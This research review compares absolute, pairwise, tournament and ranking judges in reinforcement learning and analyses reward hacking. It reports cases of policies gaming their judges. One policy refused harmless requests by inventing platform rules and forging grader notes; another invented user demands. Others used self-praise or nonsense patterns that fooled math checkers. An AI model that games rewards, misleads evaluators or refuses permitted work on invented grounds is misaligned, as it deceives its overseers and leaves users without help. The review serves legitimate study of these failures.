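Some other results don't fit a simple account of reward hacking. Three independent quality models rated the HPSv2-trained generator above the untrained one despite the oversaturation, so they detect this kind of drift poorly. UnifiedReward gave a higher average score to Pref-GRPO's images (3.26) than to those of the policy trained on UnifiedReward's scores (3.14). A policy that had learned to raise its UnifiedReward score at the expense of everything else should have scored highest. The score-trained run may instead have optimized its reward badly.

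### The unanswered problem of near ties

Before normalization, win rates have a larger standard deviation than crowded scores because they spread out between 0 and 1, and Wang and colleagues argue that this is why win rates help. But Pref-GRPO still divides by the group's standard deviation, which puts every set of rewards back on the same scale. The paper's formula counts only outright wins, so for scores of 8.9, 9.0, 9.0 and 9.1, converting to win rates raises the top answer's advantage from 1.41 to 1.61.

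The paper makes a good point that clipping large advantages would make updates smaller without changing the unreliable scores behind them. Converting the scores to win rates has the same problem, because if UnifiedReward scores the darker of two otherwise equal images even a hundredth of a point higher, the darker image still wins.

The paper comes closest to testing this in a run that randomly flipped 10% of the pairwise verdicts, which lowered the UniGenBench result only from 69.46 to 67.92. But random flips mostly cancel out, whereas the objection concerns a judge that consistently picks the darker image when nothing else separates the two. Tripathi's experiments with reworded answers suggest that text judges can behave like this.

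The conversion may have reduced the drift by limiting the reward for outliers, such as an unusually dark image that scored well above the rest of its group. That would still be a benefit of win rates, but not the one the paper claims. A run that kept UnifiedReward's scores and dropped the division would help test this explanation, but Wang and colleagues don't report one.

### Exploits without the magnifying step

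Experiments with text show that dropping GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards isn't enough to prevent hacking. *MO-GRPO* (2025) trained models to translate into Chinese using two reward functions, one of which the policy could satisfy with text that wasn't Chinese. A Llama model produced such text 14.7% of the time before training, 68.7% after training with GRPO, and 70.7% after training with Dr. GRPO, which omits the division. Fixing the reward function lowered the rate after training to 1.2% for both methods.

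*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* gives more detailed evidence, also without the division. The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model for 200 steps on each of two tasks, writing counseling replies and writing short stories. For both tasks, a preference reward model scored 16 answers per prompt. Its scores rose throughout training, but results on external benchmarks peaked and then fell, from 3.69 to 3.37 on a six-point scale for counseling and from 58.9 to 54.8 out of 100 for stories.

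The policies had learned some specific habits. The share of counseling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. Replies became longer, asked several questions at once and offered the patient a list of options. By the end of training, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The stories also tended to raise the stakes to a cosmic scale and to add sentimental epilogues after the plot had ended. The share of the policy's private reasoning traces that named the online forum the story prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%, although the reward model never scored the reasoning.

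To counter this, the researchers had a second language model, GLM 5.2, inspect a sample of 32 answers every five steps, along with their scores and whether each had a positive advantage. GLM 5.2 looked for bad habits that the reward model seemed to reward and described them as penalties. A smaller model then checked every new answer against the current list, and each penalty that applied lowered the answer's score by half a point. The system dropped a penalty once none of the sampled answers triggered it.

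The penalties raised the best counseling result from 3.69 to 3.92 and the final one from 3.37 to 3.80. For stories, the final result rose from 54.8 to 60.5. Results still declined slightly after the peak in both tasks. GLM 5.2 also served as the benchmark's judge, which could have favoured the method, but the advantage in counseling also held under two other judges.

The researchers also tried to repair the reward model by adding about 15,000 training pairs in which the preferred answer avoided the known exploits. When they trained a new policy with the updated model, the external score again rose and then fell, this time with mostly different exploits. The reward model's accuracy on held-out preferences had barely changed (78.48% before, 78.61% after), so checking it would not have revealed the problem.

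This is strong evidence that scores can inflate during training while quality declines, but weaker evidence against absolute scoring as a format. The reward model had learned from pairwise choices, so its preferences may come from those labels, and no run used a pairwise judge for comparison. Updating the criteria during training prevented most of the decline, even though the penalty judge was also absolute, reading one answer at a time and marking each bad habit as present or absent.

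### Writing-Zero's claim to resist hacking

In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on text with a pairwise judge. The judge reads two pieces of writing, formulates criteria for the task, writes a critique and gives each piece a score from 0 to 10. For every prompt, the policy writes 16 answers, and the trainer picks one at random as a temporary reference. Answers that beat it get an advantage of +1, and the others get −1. If nearly all answers win or nearly all lose, the trainer discards the group, since the reference was probably an outlier.

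They compared this set-up with GRPO on scores from a preference reward model, starting from the same untuned 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

| Result | Scores and GRPO | Pairwise judge |
|---|---|---|
| In-house writing test | 2.83 | 3.84 |
| WritingBench | 8.87 | 8.29 |
| Mean length | 1,872 | 1,292 |
| Mean length of redundant explanations | 417 | 58 |

In the redundant explanations, the policy tells the reader how well its answer meets the request. This is a clear exploit, and the pairwise-trained policy used it far less. Jia and colleagues also report that the score-trained policy degenerated into largely unreadable text, so they dismiss its higher WritingBench result as a product of hacking. If they are right, the pairwise judge prevented a serious failure.

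But the comparison changed more than the judging format. The pairwise judge reasons before giving its verdict, and the scoring model doesn't. The two had different training data, and the training algorithms also differed. The in-house test relies on a scoring model that the team trained itself, so the evidence against scores depends partly on that model's own scores. According to the paper, that model agreed well with human ratings.

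The advantage was smaller when both methods started from a model that had already learned to follow instructions. The pairwise-trained policy scored 3.93 on the in-house test and the score-trained one 3.69, both above the starting model's 3.31. The score-trained policy again did better on WritingBench, by 8.77 to 8.68. Human evaluators preferred the pairwise-trained policy on 28 of 166 prompts and the score-trained one on 18, and called the remaining 120 equal. The difference between 28 and 18 could easily be due to chance.

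The scoring model was more accurate than the pairwise judge on held-out preferences for creative writing (64.7% versus 57.5%), yet it produced the worse policy in the run from the untuned model. Accuracy on fixed answers is therefore a poor guide to how reliable a judge will stay during training. The pairwise method also magnifies near ties as much as possible, because even the narrowest win earns the full +1. If magnified gaps were enough to cause hacking, the policy trained with this method should have hacked its judge too.

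*Rubric Curriculum RL* reports a similar success with creative writing. It combines pairwise preferences with criteria that change during training, and its policy kept improving past 1,000 steps while the baselines stalled or collapsed within a few hundred. The changing criteria may explain much of the improvement, since the evolving penalties had a similar effect with scores.

### How far the image results carry over to text

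GRPO handles a score of 9.1 the same way whether it belongs to a picture or a paragraph, so the arithmetic is identical for both. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes rewards rising while outputs show artifacts, oversaturated colours and an increasingly monotonous style. A story generator that puts "galactic" into every story fails in much the same way.

The tight clustering of scores may not carry over to text. Wang and colleagues generated all eight images for a prompt from the same initial noise, which probably made them more alike than eight separately sampled texts would be. Text judges also often give whole-number scores, which turn many near ties into exact ones. The closest parallels in text are preference reward models and judges with probability-weighted scores, since both can score two answers a hundredth of a point apart.

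None of these text experiments repeats the ablation that makes Pref-GRPO informative. Repeating it would mean training one policy on a judge's scores and another on win rates computed from the same scores, then evaluating both with a gold judge. A third policy, trained on the scores without dividing by their standard deviation, would show whether any benefit came from no longer magnifying small score differences or from limiting the effect of outliers.

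## The case that each format teaches a different exploit

The gold-judge experiment is the main evidence for the third view, that the format mostly changes which exploit a policy learns. Liu and colleagues trained policies under both absolute scoring and pairwise comparison, then read what the policies had learned to write.

### Two formats with the same teacher

The gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, evaluated answers to prompts from Tulu 3, an open collection of preference data. For absolute scoring, its verdicts provided about 164,000 examples for training smaller judges, Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Non-reasoning judges learned to give the verdict directly. Reasoning judges first learned to reproduce the gold judge's reasoning and verdict, then underwent reinforcement learning that rewarded them for matching its verdicts. Pairwise judges were trained in the same way on the gold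 judge's choices between two answers. Because all the judges were trained on the gold judge's decisions, differences between the formats are unlikely to come from different standards for a good answer.

In the absolute arm, the researchers trained three policies (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B) for up to 1,200 steps, with eight answers per prompt. The pairwise arm was much smaller, with one starting policy (Llama 3.1 8B) and two judges built on Qwen3 8B, one with reasoning and one without.

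The researchers used the prompts for both kinds of judge to warn that an answer might be written to win a high score, and to instruct the judge to treat any such answer as very poor. They added this warning because policies in their preliminary runs were already producing such answers.

### Non-reasoning judges failed in both formats

The policy trained with the non-reasoning pairwise judge hacked its reward severely, as the policies under absolute scoring had. The fixed average of win rates did not prevent this.

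Liu and colleagues tried two remedies, but only under absolute scoring. One was a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy's output probabilities move away from the starting model's. They tested four penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 with the 14-billion-parameter judge and the Llama policy, and the policy hacked the judge at all four.

The other remedy was to give the 14-billion-parameter judge a rubric for each prompt, written by the gold judge, both during its training and while it judged the policy. The rubrics raised its agreement with the gold judge from 87.8 to 89.7, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The policies still hacked the judge, so a judge can evidently have good criteria and still give high scores to answers that the author of those criteria would reject.

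### Reasoning judges and the deceived gold judge

For policies trained with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold judge's scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The acceleration suggests that the policies had discovered a new strategy. The researchers inspected 100 answers from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge and found the same deceptive strategy in all of them. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times, eventually describing the strategy explicitly, but the gold judge still failed to detect it.

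So the gold judge was no longer a reliable proxy for true quality. Policies trained with either kind of judge had hacked their rewards, but the gold judge's scores revealed the hacking in only one case.

The reasoning judges had learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning, and they may have picked up its blind spots too. A control experiment fits this explanation. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, without showing them the gold judge's reasoning, the resulting policies again scored high with their own judge and low with the gold judge. Reasoning before the verdict was therefore not enough to produce policies that scored well with the gold judge. The amount of reasoning also made a difference, as a judge that wrote about 43 tokens before its verdict led to more severe hacking than one that wrote about 200.

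### What the policies learned

The policy trained under absolute scoring learned to refuse harmless requests. It cited a made-up platform rule against the task, wrote a marker suggesting that its answer had ended, and then added text that resembled a grader's note calling the refusal correct. It fitted the rule to the request, so someone who asked for an essay on good habits would be told that essays on personal development were forbidden.

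The policy trained under pairwise comparison did attempt the task. It then restated the user's request with demands the user had never made, such as rules about headings or the last word of the answer, and supplied a version that met them. The rival answer was written for the real request, so it could meet the invented demands only by accident.

| Part of the exploit | Absolute scoring | Pairwise comparison |
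|---|---|---|
| Response to the request | Refusal | An attempt at the task |
| Invented text | A platform rule against the task | Extra demands attributed to the user |
| False end markers | Yes | Yes, in large numbers |
| Praise of its own answer | Yes | Yes, repeatedly |

In both exploits, the policy replaces the standard the judge uses, either by inventing a rule that makes a refusal correct or by inventing a demand that makes a rival answer wrong. The second exploit seems well suited to comparison, because making the other answer look worse can win a comparison but doesn't help when the judge sees only one answer.

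In one example of this trick, the judge, GPT-4.1, was instructed to write its own answer to the user's request before looking at the two candidates, which should make it harder to mislead. But even its own answer followed the invented demands, and it then marked the rival down for ignoring them.

### Testing the exploits on a benchmark

That example comes from Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline. The baseline is Gemini 2.0 Flash for the 250 creative-writing prompts and o3-mini for the 500 hard prompts, which are mostly on software engineering and mathematics. The scores below include style control, a statistical adjustment for length and formatting.

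| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with a 4B absolute reasoning judge | 89.6 | 39.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with an 8B pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8 | 86.2 |
| o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 |

An 8-billion-parameter Llama model is much less capable than o3, so these scores mostly measure how badly the two policies misled GPT-4.1. (Without style control, the pairwise-trained policy scored above 97 on both sets.) The difference between the two policies is 47 points on hard prompts but within the margin of error on creative writing. Perhaps a rule against answering a programming question is harder to believe than a fussy formatting demand, though Liu and colleagues did not test this.

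The creative-writing result counts against the strict form of the third view. The refusing policy had never trained against a pairwise judge, yet it won about 90% of its comparisons. An invented ban, like an invented demand, may work in comparisons because the rival answer then breaks a rule. The exploits are not tied to a format, even if each format led its policy to a different one.

Other experiments have also found that exploits transfer. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 policies on school mathematics using the model's own verdicts on single answers. The judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while true accuracy stayed at 0.20. The wrong answers also misled Llama and Gemma judges, and a panel that required three model families to agree still accepted 55% of them.

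### How much of the difference comes from the format

The benchmark scores compare a 4-billion-parameter judge with an 8-billion-parameter one. The larger judge may have taught a more effective exploit because of its size or because it had imitated the gold judge more closely. The study also trained 8-billion-parameter absolute reasoning judges, but its main benchmark comparison does not include a policy trained with one.

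The pairwise evidence comes from a single setting, while the absolute evidence comes from several. Under absolute judging, policies that started from Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 fell far short of the Llama policy's benchmark results, and Liu and colleagues suspect that the starting model is the reason. If the starting model matters that much within one format, we can't tell from two Llama runs how much the format matters.

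Chance may also play a part. *SimHack* (2026), which recorded 325 reinforcement-learning runs on programming tasks, found that the onset of hacking depended on the training recipe and random variation during training, as well as on the model's initial tendency to hack. The sudden rise after 700 to 1,000 steps in the gold-judge experiment looks like a chance discovery, and a policy trained in a second run with the same format might have discovered a different exploit. New exploits can also appear without a change of format. In the experiment with evolving penalties, retraining the reward model on more data produced mostly different bad habits.

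Pairwise training is much slower, so two policies at the same step have received different amounts of judging computation. Arena-Hard is itself a pairwise test, which favors a policy that learned to win comparisons. A fairer test would train several policies per format, with judges of equal size, and evaluate each policy under both formats. It would also need human readers or some other check on quality, because the gold judge proved so easy to deceive.

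Neither format prevented hacking in the experiment, and neither did using a reasoning judge. The results make a format-specific exploit plausible, but they don't show that the format caused the difference in exploits.

### Which loophole a policy finds first

If a judge has many weaknesses, something must determine which one a policy exploits. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) propose a simple answer. Training can reinforce an exploit only if the policy produces it and the judge rewards it. They therefore define the exposure of a pattern as

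$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times a$$

where $N$ is the number of answers the policy writes in a training step, $p$ is the share of them that show the pattern before training starts, and $a$ is the rate at which the judge wrongly accepts it. Exposure is the number of rewarded exploits to expect per step at the start of training.

Their judges checked the policy's final answer to each mathematics problem against the known correct answer. Some judges accept obvious nonsense, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them. The researchers chose 14 such patterns and measured how often each of seven judges accepted them on 471 problems.

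The policy, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, produced these patterns on its own in only 19 of 174,760 sampled answers. So before the reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these shares across three versions of the policy. This let them vary how often the policy produced a pattern without changing how often a judge accepted it.

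They then ran GRPO for 300 steps in 36 main runs, with 256 answers per step and the judge's verdict as the only reward. A pattern counted as exploited once the rate of wrong answers that showed it and fooled the judge had risen by at least five percentage points in two evaluations in a row. This happened in 12 runs.

| Predictor | First exploit ranked top, out of 12 runs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 0.974 |
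| Judge's acceptance rate alone | 6 | 0.937 |
| Policy's production rate alone | 2 | 0.847 |
| Judge's accuracy on ordinary answers | – | 0.379 |

Lyu and colleagues calculated the AUROC on 24 of the runs. This is the probability that a predictor gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen exploited pattern than to a randomly chosen unexploited one, so random guessing would score 0.5. Acceptance alone scores well because it rules out the many patterns that a judge never accepts. It does much worse at predicting which of the patterns that could succeed will be exploited first.

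In six further runs, the researchers planted only two patterns, at a combined 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. In one run, the policy claimed special authority for its answer 2.13% of the time, and the judge accepted this on 61% of problems. The other pattern, an empty claim that a theorem proved the answer, appeared 0.59% of the time and had a 90% acceptance rate. Exposure was about 3.3 for the claim of authority and 1.4 for the theorem claim, and the policy exploited the claim of authority first, although the theorem claim fooled the judge more reliably. In all six runs, the policy first exploited the pattern with the higher exposure.

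In four more runs, the researchers blocked one pattern by rule, as a developer might after discovering a loophole. Exposure predicted the first exploit in three of these runs, while acceptance alone predicted it in none. When the researchers blocked a pattern that had dominated an earlier run, the policy switched to a different one after a delay of only 10 or 20 steps.

All the exploitation in the main runs happened on hard problems, which the untuned policy had solved only once or twice in eight attempts. The vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of the answers to these problems, so an accepted exploit's reward was well above its group's average, giving it an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems, where the judges accepted about two thirds of the answers, the advantage was only 0.7 to 0.8. Without dividing by the standard deviation, both advantages would be smaller, but their ratio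 would be roughly the same.

Exposure predicts the first exploit a policy learns, but others may follow. In six runs, a second exploit became common later, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. Once the first exploit fills most of a group, the group's average reward approaches that exploit's acceptance rate, so only something the judge accepts even more often can still become more common. Liu and colleagues described their policies' output after long training, so the invented rules and demands may have replaced earlier, cruder exploits.

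The policy's own habits can also delay an exploit that the judge would reward immediately. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a policy a fixed bonus whenever its answer contained a chosen feature. On an instruction-following task, hacking began at step 116 when the bonus was for certain words, at step 301 for a particular format and at step 478 for self-praise. Early in training, the words appeared slightly more often in good answers than in bad ones, while self-praise appeared more often in bad ones, so rewarding good answers would have encouraged the words and discouraged self-praise. Two of the eight combinations of task and feature never led to hacking, probably because the policy so rarely produced the feature.

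### Whether tests before training predict the damage

Developers usually check a judge by measuring how often it agrees with trusted labels on a fixed set of answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, explains that high agreement guarantees little because the policy changes the distribution of answers, and a judge that is accurate on the old answers may be wrong about the new ones.

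In the gold-judge experiment, a judge's agreement with the gold judge on the test set did not predict how the gold judge would later score the policies trained with it, or the deception behind those scores. Policies trained with the 14-billion-parameter rubric-assisted judge ended up with low scores, although that judge's agreement was 89.7. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge's agreement was only 85.9, and its policies ended up with very high scores.

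*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports a similar problem in mathematics, where model-based checkers were more accurate than fixed rules in static tests but more vulnerable to hacking. Lyu and colleagues retested two of the paper's judges, one a fine-tuned version of the other. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on ordinary answers (0.979 against 0.933), but policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems and exploited the original in only one. The fine-tuned judge accepted a lone brace on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. More accurate judges weren't always more vulnerable, though. The most accurate of the four main judges, at 0.985, almost never accepted a nonsense pattern, and no policy exploited it.

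Some evidence counts against this case. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, paired two small policies with eight judges in 12 combinations and had the judges mark school mathematics without seeing the correct answers. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training ended up accepting fewer additional wrong answers (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14), but their accuracy did not clearly predict how soon hacking began. The experiment was small, and judges of similar size from different families still differed widely.

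The type of exploit may explain why these results disagree. Wang's policies fooled their judges with fluent solutions that contained an ordinary mistake, such as a wrong sum in the last line. A test on the starting policy's answers includes many mistakes like that but hardly any lone braces or forged platform rules, so a judge's accuracy on the test reveals little about how it will respond to either.

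### What a change of format would alter

At the start of training, how often a policy produces a given pattern doesn't depend on which judge reads its answers. By the exposure argument, the judging format can therefore affect which exploit the policy learns first only by changing how often the judge rewards each pattern. In a pairwise comparison, that rate is the chance that an answer with the pattern beats another answer from the same group.

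The two rates could be very different. A judge that accepts a lone brace on 63% of problems might almost never prefer it to a worked solution. An answer that invents a formatting demand and meets it might score barely higher, but win most comparisons because the rival answer doesn't meet the demand. If so, the same starting policy would discover different exploits under the two formats, as the third view predicts.

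Win rates could also change how hard problems affect exploitation. Under pass/fail scoring, a pattern is reinforced when the judge accepts it more often than the group's average answer, and on hard problems that average is low. With win rates and no ties, the average is 1/2 on every problem, so a pattern has to beat more than half of the other answers in its group. Hard problems might still favour exploits, since weak attempts are easier to beat, but exploits would no longer benefit from the low acceptance rate that made them so rewarding for Lyu's policies.

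All of this is inference, because every judge in the exposure study checked one answer at a time. The study also used only one small policy, short nonsense patterns and mathematics problems with integer answers. Nobody has tested whether exposure predicts the first exploit under a pairwise judge. A test would have to measure how often each pattern beats the starting policy's ordinary answers, and measure again during training, because a pattern's win rate changes when the answers it is compared with change.

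## What changes when the judge ranks a whole group

In a ranking, an answer that uses an exploit has to place well among several answers, instead of beating one at a time as in a pairwise comparison. The way the trainer obtains the ranking determines which answers the judge reads together. The four common methods can turn the same preferences into quite different rewards.

### Four ways to rank four answers

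Suppose that, among the same four explanations of the tides, the judge consistently prefers A (clear) to B (long-winded), B to C (too difficult) and C to D (wrong).

The simplest method puts all four answers into one prompt and asks the judge to rank them. *From Absolute to Relative* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2026) rewards each answer with the share of the others it outranks. Comparing every pair takes six calls and gives the same rewards if the verdicts don't contradict each other.

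A method that needs fewer comparisons picks one answer at random as a pivot and compares each of the others with it. If the judge only names a winner, much of the order is lost. With B as the pivot, C and D both lose, so C, which is merely difficult, gets the same reward as D, which is wrong. With A as the pivot, all three others lose. The temporary reference in Writing-Zero is a pivot of this kind. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) reduces the problem by having the judge score both answers from 0 to 10 in each comparison, so C can still finish above D.

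In a knockout tournament, the trainer draws pairs at random, and the winner of each pair earns a point and advances. Four answers need three comparisons. Suppose the answers, from best to worst, are A, B, C and D. If the draw pairs A with B and C with D, A ends with two points, C with one, and B and D with none. B is second best but earns nothing because it met A in the first round. Repeating the tournament with new draws and adding up the points corrects for this.

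| Method | Calls | Rewards for A, B, C, D | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordering | 1 | 1, 0.67, 0.33, 0 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| Every pair | 6 | 1, 0.67, 0.33, 0 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| B as pivot, wins only | 3 | 1, 0.67, 0, 0 | +1.35, +0.58, −0.96, −0.96 |
| One tournament (A–B, C–D) | 3 | 1, 0, 0.5, 0 | +1.51, −0.90, +0.30, −0.90 |
| Average of many tournaments | 3 each | 1, 0.33, 0.17, 0 | +1.65, −0.11, −0.55, −0.99 |

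Even after many draws, the tournament favours the winner more than the other methods do, and B's advantage is slightly negative. A tournament should therefore reward an exploit that wins almost every comparison more than one that lifts a poor answer into the middle of the group.

### Tournaments for research reports

*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen et al., 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to write long research reports using web search. The policy wrote eight reports per question. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge assessed them against five to seven criteria that GPT-4o had written for that question before training.

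They tried two kinds of tournament. One was a knockout in pairs, which takes seven judge calls for eight reports. In the other, the judge picked the best two of every four reports until two remained, which takes three calls. They ran each kind with one, two, three, four and eight repeats, for ten runs in all. The table gives overall scores on Deep Research Bench, with the training judge's model as the evaluator.

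| Reward | After 600 steps | After 1,100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 32.13 | – |
| One overall score, GRPO | 38.60 | 32.14 |
| One overall score, Dr. GRPO | 35.95 | 37.38 |
| One score per criterion, GRPO | 42.79 | 41.20 |
| One score per criterion, Dr. GRPO | 36.97 | 37.51 |
| One score per criterion, GDPO | 40.61 | 50.71 |
| Win rates over every pair | 46.25 | 50.57 |
| Ten tournament runs | 41.17 to 52.28 | 46.04 to 55.09 |

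The paper reports a lead of 4.52 points over the strongest baseline, which is the gap between the best tournament and the win rates. But GDPO, a variant of GRPO that normalizes each criterion's scores separately, scored slightly higher than the win rates. The bigger problem is that the lead compares the best of ten tournament runs with a single run of each baseline. The ten runs averaged 51.8, only 1.2 points above the win rates, and four scored below them. More repeats didn't reliably help. Between the two checkpoints, the knockout with three repeats dropped from 52.28 to 47.81, while the one with four rose from 46.33 to 55.04. On a second benchmark, HealthBench-Professional, win rates over every pair (51.69) beat three of the four tournament versions.

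In the scoring runs with one overall score, GRPO lost everything it had gained by step 1,100, while Dr. GRPO kept improving slowly. That is what one would expect if dividing by the standard deviation magnifies meaningless score gaps, although each result comes from one training run. GDPO also used absolute scores and matched the win rates, so a good policy did not require comparison.

Yang and colleagues didn't measure hacking directly, but they did re-evaluate policies from step 600 with a different judge, Qwen3-30B. Four tournament versions scored between 38.64 and 43.06, against 35.50 for win rates and at most 33.53 for scoring, so their advantage didn't depend on using the training judge as evaluator. The policy trained with GRPO on one score per criterion was the best of the scoring runs under the training judge but the worst of all the trained policies under the new one (24.22). It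 may have learned quirks specific to the training judge. The two judges may still share exploitable weaknesses, since both belong to the Qwen family and Zhou's experiments showed that exploits can transfer even between families. The check also leaves out the later policies, which had the highest scores.

Tournaments take longer than their call counts suggest. A single knockout needs seven calls per question, one fewer than giving each report an overall score, but training took about 60 hours, compared with an average of 11 for the scoring methods and 89 for win rates over every pair. Each comparison includes two long reports, and later rounds can't start until earlier ones finish.

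### Reading one, two or three answers at a time

Aggarwal and colleagues, most of them at Meta, call their method RLLM, short for reinforcement learning with a language model as the reward model. For mathematics, they mostly used judges that score one answer at a time. For open-ended requests, they compared several judging formats, using the same 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as both policy and judge. The policy trained on 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and wrote eight answers to each.

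| What the judge reads | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 37.5 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| One answer | 40.1 | 5.3 | 12.4 |
| An answer and the pivot | 41.0 | 6.3 | 13.9 |
| Every pair | 43.9 | 8.5 | 14.7 |
| Every set of three | 42.0 | 10.1 | 13.1 |

These are win rates against a fixed opponent, with AlpacaEval's adjusted for length. On hard prompts, win rates rose as the judge read more answers together. On the other two tests, comparing every pair of answers produced the highest win rates, though the margins of error for creative writing overlap.

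This is a cleaner test of the format than most, because the same judge model gives numerical scores in every condition. But the conditions differ in how many scores each answer receives. An answer gets one score when the judge reads it alone, two when the judge compares it with the pivot in both orders, and 14 when the judge compares every pair in both orders. Averaging more scores reduces noise, which could explain part of the improvement. In a fairer baseline, the judge would read each answer alone and score it 14 times.

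The experiment measured final win rates but did not measure hacking. On Arena-Hard, with the same evaluator, GPT-4.1, the policy that invented demands in the gold-judge experiment won about 90% of its comparisons. The win rates of 5% to 15% here suggest that none of these policies found anything as effective, but they don't rule out smaller exploits.

### A model trained to rank

Niu and colleagues built a Ranking Reward Model that reads four answers and predicts their order in a single pass. For a group of eight, the trainer splits the answers into two sets of four. The model never compares answers across the sets, so the best answer in a weak set can get the same initial rank as the best in a strong one.

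In their writing experiment, they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy and evaluated it on WritingBench. They also repeated the ablation that Wang and colleagues had done with images, training one policy on a model's scores and another on ranks computed from those scores.

| Training reward | From scores | From ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork reward model (8B) | 72.88 | 73.64 |
| URM reward model (8B) | 73.12 | 74.71 |
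| Ranking Reward Model | – | 81.33 |

The untrained policy scored 70.06. Converting scores to ranks added 0.76 and 1.59 points, about as little as it had on UniGenBench. Replacing the judge added much more, but the new judge differed in its training data as well as its format. It is surprising that the ranking model did so much better than the scoring models, because a scoring model largely determined the order of answers in the ranking model's training data.

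One possible explanation is that ranking in context produces better judgments. Another is that the policy learned something that WritingBench rewards but readers wouldn't, as Jia and colleagues concluded about their score-trained policy. Niu and colleagues report only final quality for writing, so their results can't distinguish between the two.

An ablation in mathematics shows that little of a gain may depend on the ranking itself. Plain GRPO averaged 36.3% on four benchmarks. The average rose to 37.5% when a program placed correct answers above incorrect ones and ordered the rest at random, and to 38.0% when the Ranking Reward Model ordered the rest. The random order thus accounted for 1.2 of the 1.7 points gained, although it contained no information about quality beyond correctness.

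Ranking in a single pass at least takes little compute. For 100 training steps, Niu and colleagues estimate 79 GPU-hours with the ranking model and 86 with a scoring model.

### Cycles and reversals

Tripathi and colleagues measured how often comparisons by two Llama 3 judges contradicted each other on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They counted a contradiction when a judge preferred A to B and B to C but did not prefer A to C. This happened in 10.8% of cases with the 8-billion-parameter judge and 7.6% with the 70-billion-parameter one. A group of eight answers contains 56 sets of three, so if these rates applied to every set, each group would have about four to six contradictions.

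Many of these are probably close calls. A cycle between types of answer is more serious. Suppose a judge prefers brief answers to detailed ones because they are clearer, detailed answers to cautious ones because they are more informative, and cautious answers to brief ones because they mention risks. If 60% of the policy's answers are brief and the other two types make up 20% each, the expected win rates are

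- 0.5 for brief answers,
- 0.3 for detailed answers,
- 0.7 for cautious answers,

with comparisons between answers of the same type counted as even. Training then favours caution. Once most answers are cautious, detailed answers win more often, and when those become common, brief answers do. The policy has no stable best answer to settle on and can go round in circles without improving, and the average win rate, fixed at 1/2, gives no warning.

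A tournament hides cycles in the judge's preferences because it still produces a single winner. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and all three beat D. In a four-answer knockout, whichever of the three meets D in the first round wins the tournament. If A draws D, B eliminates C and then loses to A in the final. Repeating the tournament with new draws evens this out, but a single tournament rewards an answer for a lucky draw.

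Ranking all the answers in one call rules out cycles, but the judge can still reverse its order of two answers when a third one changes. Tripathi and colleagues had the same Llama 3 judges rank answers A, B and C, then replaced C with D and checked whether the order of A and B reversed.

| Judge | Replaced answer shown last | Replaced answer shown first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.5% | 17.0% |
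| Llama 3 70B | 7.1% | 13.5% |

Neither A nor B had changed, so a judge whose ratings of them were fixed would have kept them in the same order. Some reversals may be random, and the study doesn't report how often the judges ranked identical input differently. But randomness alone wouldn't obviously explain why reversals were more common when the replaced answer came first. The judge may use the first answer as a standard for the others, though A and B also moved to later positions in that condition, which may have affected the result.

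For training, a reversal means an answer can gain or lose reward because of which other answers are in its group. Comparing every pair avoids this particular problem because the prompt contains no third answer.

### Preference in several dimensions

Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, start from a preference model that can represent cycles. Their model gives each answer a position in each of three two-dimensional planes, which they suggest roughly correspond to trade-offs such as helpfulness against verbosity. Within a plane, one answer beats another if it lies less than half a turn ahead of it around the centre, so three answers spaced evenly around a circle form a cycle in which each beats the next. The model processes each answer separately and a formula compares their positions, so the number of model calls grows only in proportion to the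 size of the group.

The method, GPRL, calculates how far each answer beats the others in its group in every plane, normalizes each plane's results separately, and adds them up with weights that depend on the prompt. A monitor tracks how much of the variation between answers comes from each plane. If one plane begins to dominate, the system lowers its weight and strengthens the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

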